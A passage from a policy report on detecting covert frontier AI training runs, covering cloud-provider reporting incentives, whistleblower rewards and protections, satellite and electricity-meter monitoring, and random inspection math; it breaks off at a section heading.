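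*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by economist Előd Takáts, models how fines can make a bank's reports of suspicious transactions uninformative. The bank judges how suspicious each transaction is, but the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it considers less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

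The same thing could happen with cloud providers. Suppose they handle 10,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are covert runs. They privately put the chance that a job is covert at 30 percent for 20 of the jobs, 1 percent for another 200, 0.05 percent for 2,000 more, and about 0.01 percent for the rest. Each report costs a provider $5,000 in staff time and lost goodwill, so it reports a job whenever the chance that the job is covert, multiplied by the expected fine for missing a covert run, is more than $5,000. The authority can investigate 200 reports a year, and picks them at random because they all look alike.

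| Expected fine for missing a covert run | Lowest chance worth reporting | Reports filed | Covert runs among them | Covert runs the authority finds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 220 | 8 | 7.3 |
| $20 million | 0.025% | 2,220 | 9 | 0.8 |
| $100 million | 0.005% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 |

Raising the fine from $100,000 to $1 million helps a little. Raising it to $20 million picks up a ninth covert run, but all nine are then mixed in with more than 2,000 harmless jobs.

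Takáts suggested lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $95,000 per report would lead providers to once again report only jobs with at least a 0.5 percent chance of being covert. The $20 million fine would still give them a reason to watch their customers carefully. But a fee that size would be hard to defend politically, and it might discourage a provider from reporting a real suspicion.

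Banks seem to file many reports that nobody follows up. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their 2017 reports and found that a median of 4 percent led to follow-up from law enforcement. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10 percent of such reports further. Both follow-up figures are old, and the American one comes from an industry that wants lighter reporting duties. They also understate the reports' usefulness, since investigators search the accumulated reports years later when they already have a suspect.

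An AI authority can avoid making providers guess how suspicious it might later find a customer. This is easier for it than for bank regulators, because the size of a computing job is measurable and few customers rent at frontier scale. The authority could require a standard record of every job above a fixed size and fine providers only for omitting or falsifying one. Providers could still report real suspicions separately, with their evidence and an estimate of how likely the job is to be covert, so that the authority knew which to investigate first.

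### Runs that no independent provider can see

Some leading AI companies train in their own data centers or in those of a close partner. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these data centers, so that a company could not escape them by calling its computing internal. The authority would then get records, but from employees of the company that may be hiding the run.

Workload classifiers have the same problem. A customer who rents chips does not control the provider's monitoring system, but someone who owns the chips could switch the monitoring off or alter its readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore consider their results valid for owners only if the hardware protects the sensors and monitoring software from tampering. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter is more promising here because the authority would install and own it. It could cover a developer's own data center if the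 authority knew about the site and had the right to enter it.

A state project may run entirely in the government's own facilities, with no outside provider involved at all.

If four in ten covert runs used rented chips, and providers caught 90 percent of those, they would catch 36 percent of all covert runs. Even if providers caught every run on rented chips, they would catch only 40 percent of the total, far below the 95 percent target. The share of runs using rented chips would probably fall once developers learned that providers were reporting, because more of them would buy chips instead. Buying leaves sales records that the chip register can use. If the developer or the state already owns enough chips, there is no new sale to record, and the people most likely to know about the run are those working on it.

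## Getting staff to report

A power meter can show that thousands of chips are training a model, but an engineer working on a covert run may know what the model is for, who ordered it and which records are false. Staff can also expose sites that the authority doesn't know about and so has not metered.

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each type of violation, including many who aren't researchers. The table adapts their list to covert training runs and adds what each group might not know.

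| Worker | What they might notice | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | The purpose and size of the run, or changes to lawful work that help to hide it | Whether managers declared the run |
| Staff who operate the cluster | Jobs that don't match the official records | What the model is for |
| Builders, electricians, maintenance and security staff | A building with power and cooling for thousands of chips | Whether the chips will train models or serve customers |
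| Suppliers' staff | Chips or equipment going to an unexpected address | Who will use them |
| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | Payments through a front company | The technical details |
| Executives and officials | The decision to hide the run | Little |

An electrician who wires a supposed cold-storage warehouse for 17 megawatts of computers knows that the owner is lying about the building, and can report it without understanding AI. Hiding a site can also bring in more witnesses. For example, a developer could put a data center underwater to avoid satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building one, and their staff could talk.

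Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most construction, maintenance and supplier staff. A covert project could be smaller. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and they cite an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

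### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

There is no track record of staff exposing covert training runs, so the evidence has to come from whistleblowing about other kinds of wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is based on a random sample of 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

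Over 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80 percent of those were executives or mid-level employees. At least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons, although at least a third also held a grudge. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, about half damaged their careers, and four received death threats.

In most cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years, whereas a covert run may last only 4.5 months. If whistleblowers exposed covert runs at a constant rate, with half exposed within three years, they would expose only 8 percent within 4.5 months and 37 percent within 24 months.

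Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is seriously biased, because it includes only people who reported successfully and whose cases became famous. To learn what makes people report, we would also need to study those who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. If 87 percent of them had moral objections too, moral objections would not explain why some people speak up. Selecting famous cases probably distorts other figures as well. For example, only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but people who report successfully and stay anonymous rarely become famous.

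The three-year figure could be too low or too high. The sample leaves out wrongdoing that nobody ever exposed, which makes exposure look faster. But short violations that ended quietly are less likely to become famous, which makes exposure look slower. The three years also include time before the whistleblower discovered the problem and time after the first report, which others may have ignored. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, and half of them reported it inside their own organization first. An authority might therefore save time by giving staff a direct way to reach it.

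### How many people have to know

Suppose that each insider has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting a covert run in any given year, independently of the others. With n insiders, the probability that at least one reports within t years is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^(n × t)

For 200 insiders and one year, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For 20 insiders it is only 10 percent.

| People who know | 4.5 months | 8.6 months | 1 year | 24 months |
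|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 31% | 51% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

For a 95 percent chance of at least one report within 4.5 months, there would have to be about 1,600 insiders, or 200 insiders who each had about a 4 percent yearly chance of reporting instead of 0.5 percent. Staff are therefore much more useful against slow runs. They may also know about a project long before training starts. If 200 people spend a year preparing a 4.5-month run, the chance that at least one of them reports before it ends rises from 31 to 75 percent.

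The 0.5 percent figure is an assumption. We can't estimate the real figure from Beri and Baker's cases, because they don't show how many people knew about similar wrongdoing and kept quiet.

The assumption of independence is even more doubtful, since colleagues share an employer, a culture and often a view of whether the project is justified. Suppose that half of all covert projects have staff who never report, and that each insider in the other half has a 1 percent yearly chance of reporting. The average chance per insider is still 0.5 percent, but 200 insiders now give a 43 percent chance of detection in a year instead of 63 percent. Adding more insiders could never raise the chance of detection above 50 percent. If only one project in ten had staff willing to talk, the limit would be 10 percent.

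People also tend to speak up together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their right to warn the public. A joint report from 13 people is stronger evidence than a report from one, but it gives the authority only one chance to learn of a problem. A developer can weaken the network further by dividing up the work so that 180 of the 200 staff believe they are working on a lawful project.

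### When AI agents do the work

If AI agents take over most engineering, a project that once needed 200 people might need only 20. By the calculation above, the chance of a report within a year would drop from 63 to 10 percent. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to lead the organization, build and maintain the data centers, and perhaps oversee the AI systems. But a project that uses an existing data center would need few builders.

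Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". Governments could require developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves. Whatever silenced one copy of a model would probably silence every copy, so a thousand copies would not be equivalent to a thousand independent employees.

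### Rewards and protection

Reporting can be expensive for staff. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after media coverage but that the law offered little protection.

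The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, with a higher share if the penalties are too small. The reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and a company could break the law together, use the reward to pay the penalty, and split what is left.

Suppose an engineer who reports a covert run has a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $1 million. If one such report in four leads to a penalty, the reward would have to be $4 million to make up for that loss. If the reward is 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, the penalty would have to be $13 million to $40 million. The engineer would receive at most $330,000 from the New York penalties of about $1.1 million calculated earlier. An authority could solve this by guaranteeing a minimum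 reward from a public fund, which would also help when a developer cannot pay a fine.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how well rewards work. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. The evidence is mixed on whether money weakens moral motives. Paying staff a share of the penalty could also tempt them to wait until the violation grew. Since a late report is much less useful here, the authority should pay most for reports made before training begins.

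Money won't help someone who is afraid of being identified. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. But anonymity is hard to keep, especially when only three people in a team of 20 know a particular fact. Two of the four whistleblowers in the sample who sought anonymity later lost it. The authority should remove identifying details before it confronts a developer and, where possible, find other evidence to cite.

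The law can also forbid retaliation and cancel contracts that require silence. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would do both for employees, suppliers, contractors, public officials and family members. It would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

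Many staff would need advice before reporting. A technician who sees a large training job may not know whether the developer declared it. Beri and Baker suggest an advice body that could tell people whether they have reasonable grounds to report and help them cope with the strain of reporting. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half had stress-related health problems. The authority should also advertise this service to electricians and suppliers' staff, since they are less likely than researchers to know that the rules exist.

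### Asking staff directly

The authority can ask staff for information instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. The visits would also help staff whose employer watches their phones and computers, because encryption doesn't protect a message from a camera pointed at the screen.

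Employees could check their employer's declarations during these visits. An engineer who spent three months on a training run would notice if it was missing. The developer would load the relevant records onto a computer, and the employee would read them while representatives of both sides stayed in the room, where they couldn't see the screen. Both sides would agree in advance on the permitted questions, which would protect trade secrets.

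Quarterly visits would give each employee at least one opportunity to speak privately during a 4.5-month run. If 20 people knew about the run and each had a 5 percent chance of revealing it at a visit, a single round would detect it 64 percent of the time. Nobody has measured how likely employees are to reveal a run, and they could coordinate their lies. The developer could also leave some people off the list of employees or send impostors. Inspectors can compare the list with publications and social media profiles, and test whether interviewees know what their jobs require. Interviewing everyone is impractical at the largest firms, since the chip maker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees.

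Signed statements are cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that organizations likely to do forbidden research regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each asserting that no such research is under way. The proposal follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires chief executives to personally certify financial reports and makes false certification a crime. Scher expects these statements to fail against a highly competent adversary.

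A developer could choose five signers who know nothing about a covert run, so the authority should choose the signers itself. If 20 of 200 staff know about the run, five random signers would include at least one of them 41 percent of the time, and 20 random signers would do so 89 percent of the time. That person would then have to refuse to sign, report the run or commit a crime by signing.

### The law in December 2026

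California's SB 53 protects reports about safety only if the danger is "catastrophic", a threshold Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes most engineers and all electricians.

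Most other state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. An engineer who reveals a secret training run that nobody had a duty to declare may therefore have no protection.

The EU protects more people because its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. The directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, although the website artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply the change. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool for people who work with AI developers. Whistleblowers can use it to answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

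The EU's AI Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An employee who reported a 4.5-month training run on its first day might hear nothing until the run was two-thirds complete, or already over. Reports of ongoing training need a much faster response.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to a U.S. Senate committee in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). None of the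 AI whistleblower proposals appears to have become law by early December.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the original bill but want several changes. Under the bill, employees would have to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation, and they could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. But the bill would not fine companies for retaliating, protect a foreign employee's visa, or protect outside evaluators from retaliation by the developers whose models they test. An electrician employed by a building contractor might also be unprotected if the developer, rather than the contractor, retaliated.

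The bill's most important gap for a sentinel network is that it doesn't cover violations of state law. New York's registration rule is a state law, so an employee who reported an unregistered developer would have to prove a substantial danger to qualify for federal protection. Even then, the bill would protect the employee only if the employer had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete this condition because an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

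### Mistaken and malicious tips

Most tips will not lead to a covert run. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips may have been honest or useful, but the SEC still had to read them. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say it has only 30 to 50 people for this work, or roughly 500 or more tips per person per year.

An AI authority could clear up many honest mistakes by comparing each tip with its register of declared runs. If a technician reports a suspicious job and the developer has declared a run of the same size and date at that site, the authority can probably close the case without contacting the developer. The law should protect anyone who reports on reasonable grounds, even if the report turns out to be wrong, because punishing mistakes would discourage the cautious people whose reports are most reliable.

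Some people will lie to win a reward or hurt a rival. Baker and colleagues would pay only when independent evidence confirms the allegation, which removes most of the profit from inventing one. The authority also should not impose penalties based on a tip alone. If false accusations often succeeded, honest developers would expect fines whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the rules. But a grudge is not a good reason to dismiss a tip, since at least ten of the 30 successful whistleblowers had one.

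A government could also plant false tips to waste the inspectors' time. The draft treaty allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, so a few convincing false tips could use up a large share of them. The authority needs a second check before it sends inspectors, especially when a tip comes from someone it can't question further.

### When reporting is treason

A state that runs its own covert project can defeat many of these measures. It can choose a small, loyal team, watch them closely and tell each person as little as possible. It can also treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason. The draft treaty forbids retaliation, but a state already violating it has little reason to respect that clause. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments may see rewards for reporting as payments to citizens to defect.

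If fear cut each insider's yearly chance of reporting from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent, 200 insiders would have only a 10 percent chance of exposing the project within a year. Over a 4.5-month run, the chance would be less than 4 percent. Secrecy laws don't silence everyone. Intelligence accounted for a fifth of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample, more than any other industry. But nearly three-quarters of the cases occurred in the United States, so they are weak evidence about countries with tighter control over their citizens.

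Scher still expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Unlike scheduled interviews, intelligence gathering doesn't need the suspected state's cooperation. Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly declare that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Even if a leader had secretly approved a run and didn't mean the declaration, it could give subordinates a legal defense for reporting the run.

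The authority may find it easier to get reports from people the state doesn't control, such as former employees living abroad and the staff of foreign suppliers. It can also look for researchers who disappear from public work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Their treaty would allow inspectors to monitor where people with relevant expertise work. If 40 well-known researchers in one country left their jobs and stopped publishing within a few months, the authority would have good reason to ask where they had gone. The government might say they had joined a lawful military project, and the authority would then need some way to look for the site.

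## Checking unreported sites with power data, satellite images and random inspections

Declarations, cloud records and tips depend on people who know about a site and are willing to report it. If no reports arrive from a region, there may be no covert run there, or people may be too afraid to report one. The authority therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone at the site. Chips take up space, use electricity and give off heat, so the authority can search satellite images and electricity records for signs of them. It can also send inspectors to places where neither shows anything unusual.

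Nuclear inspectors already combine some of these methods. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note that the IAEA uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its inspections. Baker and colleagues expect images to help most when inspectors can visit suspect sites.

### What marks a data center from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group catalogs AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish these facilities from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

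Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From this, their model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Permits are a useful second source for other sites because American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators.

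Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. But when SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released one to show activity inside a Texas data center, the site was a bitcoin mine. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so they give the authority an address to compare with its register.

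Epoch AI's public catalog has grown quickly since the version that located about 15 percent of chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. However, the group usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a permit and then looks for the building. A covert site would offer few such leads, so this method would probably find a much smaller share of hidden sites.

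### The size at which images stop working

AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are weak evidence, because a program that recognizes half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

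The limit is plausible for physical reasons, though, because smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten trace the change at four sizes, counting about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What images can show | Prospects for finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Good, and the site would be difficult to hide |
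| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Good, unless someone is deliberately hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a site that can fit in a 12-meter container | Close to none |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think the authority can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively conceal them. Epoch AI also warns that Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The authority therefore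 can't clear a large building just because an image shows no cooling equipment.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But for now, an authority relying on satellites could expect to notice the 4.5-month run on 10,700 chips only if most of the chips were in one place.

Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images, but they also show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to the aircraft. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect underground cooling machinery only from nearby, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

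### What electricity records add

A developer could also train one model across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies this as a loophole in the institute's draft treaty, which sets a registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Parshall therefore asks whether an authority could use electricity records to find a cluster of exactly 16 chips.

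Such a cluster draws about 16 kilowatts, or about 26 kilowatts with cooling, which is about as much as 20 American households use. No ordinary home uses that much, so the search can concentrate on the country's roughly 21 million commercial and industrial meters.

The first measure is average load, a building's annual electricity use divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, which is far too many to visit.

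Load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, narrows the list. A shop that averages 25 kilowatts and peaks at 50 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of businesses that close at night. A cluster that trains around the clock has a load factor close to 1. Parshall examined 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts and found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would need a closer look. About 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record use often enough for this test, but collecting the data raises privacy objections.

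Parshall concludes that an authority could almost always identify a cluster with its own meter. A few months earlier, Koopmanschap and Barten were much more pessimistic, expecting even a load of 100 kilowatts to blend in with the refrigerators, telephone exchanges and other equipment that businesses run day and night. Parshall counted how many buildings actually use power that steadily and found very few. But most of the 796 buildings belonged to universities and public bodies, so cold stores and telephone exchanges may be underrepresented, and the true number of lookalikes could be well above 7,000.

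A cluster connected ahead of any customer's meter would not appear in those records, but the utility can find it with an energy balance. Suppose a power line supplies 5,000 kilowatts, its customers' meters add up to 4,770, and the utility expects the wires to lose 200 as heat. The remaining 30 kilowatts are going somewhere without a meter.

An error of half a percent in the customers' readings would be 24 kilowatts, nearly as much as the whole cluster. A sudden jump in the unexplained load is easier to look for, because a constant error doesn't affect it. When Parshall tested this on recordings from the Caltech campus, a 26-kilowatt jump was five to seven times the normal variation, but only slightly larger than the biggest jump that ordinary equipment caused on a typical day. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would cause no jump until it stopped or restarted.

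The authority should measure power as close to the buildings as it can. Parshall added the load of a simulated 16-chip cluster to the readings from one campus building, and a program detected the cluster switching on in 98 to 100 percent of trials, with at most 2.5 false alarms a week. When the load was added to readings from the line that supplies the whole campus, which carries about 20 times as much power as the building, the program's detection rate was no higher than it would have been with no cluster.

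### How a Canadian utility found thousands of hidden loads

The Canadian utility BC Hydro has dealt with hidden loads of about this size. Indoor cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity, and BC Hydro estimated its total losses from theft at about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts and that there were around 4,000 sites at the peak. Before it had smart meters, the utility recorded only about 430 to 590 thefts a year.

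BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program* describes how the utility responded to electricity theft. From 2011 it installed 1.93 million smart meters, inventoried its distribution system, analyzed the data and increased field inspections. Theft fell by more than 80 percent, exceeding the 75 percent target.

Energy balancing on whole power lines can explain only part of the fall in electricity theft. Parshall points out that BC Hydro began connecting devices on its lines to the theft program in October 2014, but theft had been declining since 2012. The earlier fall came from customers' meters and analysis of individual transformers. By the end of 2015, the utility had about 9,100 measuring points on its grid, many of them on equipment it already owned.

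The case shows that a utility can find loads as small as a 16-chip cluster across a territory larger than France. But the 80 percent reduction doesn't mean the utility would detect 80 percent of covert clusters, because some growers may have started paying instead of stealing. The reduction also took several years, whereas a covert run may last 4.5 months.

BC Hydro also had a strong reason to look for theft, which was costing its customers about $100 million a year. The detection work paid for itself within 12 months. A utility loses nothing to a covert developer who pays for electricity, so the authority would have to order the search and probably pay for it.

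### How many random visits it takes

Neither of these electricity checks works well for a small cluster that shares a meter with a large business. The business pays for the power, so the energy balance shows no missing electricity, and the cluster may barely change the business's total consumption. To find such clusters, the authority needs random inspections, which a developer cannot predict.

Suppose there are N candidate sites, of which K contain part of a covert run, and inspectors visit n of them at random. They reach any particular hidden site with probability n/N, so they miss it with probability 1 − n/N. As long as K is small compared with N, the probability of missing all K is very close to (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself K times. The probability of finding at least one is then:

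P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

If inspectors visit a random 10 percent of candidate sites, they have a 10 percent chance of finding a training run at a single site and a 96 percent chance of finding one spread over 30 sites. Dividing a run among many sites gives inspectors more chances to detect it, just as contagion gives a clinic more chances to detect a disease.

To find the number of visits for a chosen probability, rearrange the formula:

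n = N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)]

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need 131 sites with 16 chips each. About 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much power as such a cluster, so they could contain one without a conspicuous rise in their electricity use. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster, inspectors would need to visit about 5,300 of these sites at random (235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131))), or about 2,650 a year.

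A single visit has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding part of the run. Over 5,300 visits, inspectors would find three hidden sites on average and have a 5 percent chance of finding none. Allowing them to return to sites they had already visited, so that no owner felt safe after a visit, would add only about 60 visits to the total.

The number of visits depends heavily on the size of the run. It also doubles if inspectors fail to notice half of the hidden clusters they visit, because each visit then counts for half as much:

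| Size of the run | 16-chip sites it needs | Visits a year if inspectors miss nothing | Visits a year if they miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |

For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Finding the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take less than a tenth as many inspections if inspectors missed nothing, and less than a fifth as many if they missed half. Finding the 10²⁵ FLOP run would take nearly as many inspections as OSHA carries out if inspectors missed nothing, and 1.6 times as many if they missed half.

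Better algorithms could therefore make random inspection require many more visits. If a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today came to need only 10²⁵, the number of visits would rise ninefold. That tenfold drop in compute would take nearly six years at the 50 percent yearly improvement that Parshall assumes under a strict treaty, or about two years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

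### How the numbers change with the run and the rules

These figures assume that inspectors know the size of the hidden clusters. If they don't, they must also visit enough of the larger candidate sites, and Parshall's estimate for a 10²⁶ FLOP run rises from 2,649 to 6,748 visits a year. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it rises from 24,112 to 39,966, which is more inspections than OSHA carries out each year.

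Larger clusters are easier to find because fewer places can supply their power. The 24-month run on 2,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, draws about 3 megawatts. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power for that load to be less than a fifth of their total. If the whole run is at one of these sites, inspectors have to visit nearly all of them, which takes only 329 visits a year. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of missing the cluster, they have to go through the list several times, which takes 1,525 visits a year.

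That last figure is optimistic because it treats each visit as an independent chance of detection. If one inspector fails to recognize a cluster, the next one probably will too. Sending a different team with different equipment would help more than repeating the same inspection.

Detecting a fast training run takes about as many inspectors as detecting a slow one when both use small sites. To finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 4.5 months instead of two years, a developer would need roughly 700 sites of 16 chips. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those sites after about 1,000 visits. Making those visits within 4.5 months requires a rate of about 2,700 a year, almost the same as for the slow run.

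The authority can also write rules that make inspections more effective. MIRI revised its draft treaty so that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must register, whatever their speed. In this kind of distributed training, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so staying under the memory limit means using a smaller model and training it for longer to reach the same performance. Parshall calculates that the rule would raise the number of sites for the 10²⁶ FLOP run from 131 to 298 and cut the necessary visits to 1,172 a year. More sites would also require more electricians and technicians, who might report the run.

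Finding one site achieves little unless it leads inspectors to the others, because a developer with 131 sites would lose less than 1 percent of its computing power. MIRI thinks inspectors may find evidence linking one cluster to the rest of the network, so they should be ready to secure machines and network records on their first visit.

The list of 235,000 candidates is also shorter than it should be. Parshall leaves out sites where the cluster would add 20 percent or more to the load, assuming the authority would notice the increase in electricity records. But a simple program that Parshall tested for flagging such increases missed 17 to 26 percent of the clusters. Returning the missed sites to the list nearly doubles the number of random visits needed. If inspectors also miss half of the clusters they visit, detecting the 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 10,000 visits a year, which is still only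 a third of OSHA's total.

The simple program is also too slow to catch short training runs, because it flags a site only after its electricity use has stayed high for six months. Parshall expects better methods to detect more, but nobody has yet measured how well they would work as a nationwide screen.

Visits guided by good data should find far more violations than random ones. The Spanish utility Endesa carried out about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases, or one in six. Covert training would be much rarer than fraud, so an AI authority shouldn't expect to match that rate. It should still check unusual loads first and use random visits for the sites it can't rule out from its data.

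### Where the electricity data fall short

Parshall's method covers only power from the grid, and some data centers generate their own. The authority would need other evidence for those sites, such as satellite images of turbines, air-quality permits and records of fuel deliveries. In the United States, power plants report their generation every month. If a factory has its own plant, inspectors can compare the plant's reported generation with what the factory sells to the grid and what its production should require.

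Nearly all the building counts and electricity readings come from the United States. The main survey of commercial buildings dates from 2018, and the tests on power lines took place at two research campuses in California. A country with a tenth as many candidate sites would need a tenth as many visits to find the same run, but it might have fewer smart meters to help identify those sites. Each country would have to count its own candidate sites before planning inspections.

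The most serious limit is that the data can be falsified. Parshall considers a government searching for private developers on its own territory, with meters it can trust. If the government itself is behind the run, it can order the utility to alter the records and steer inspectors away from the site. Of the three methods, only satellite imaging would then be available to outsiders without the government's cooperation, and it works best on sites above 10 megawatts.

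Foreign inspectors could not make up for this with random visits under the draft treaty's limit of 20 short-notice inspections a year. Forty random visits over two years would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding the run with 131 sites. A treaty body should therefore save its visits for places where images, chip records or tips already raise suspicion. For random inspections, it would have to rely on each country's own inspection service and check that service's work, for example by watching the random draw of sites and sending observers on a sample of visits chosen by the treaty body.

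## Setting alarm thresholds and paying for false alarms

A treaty body with only 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country can't inspect after every alarm. Most alarms will be false, judging by the first worked example in this report.

### Why most alarms are false

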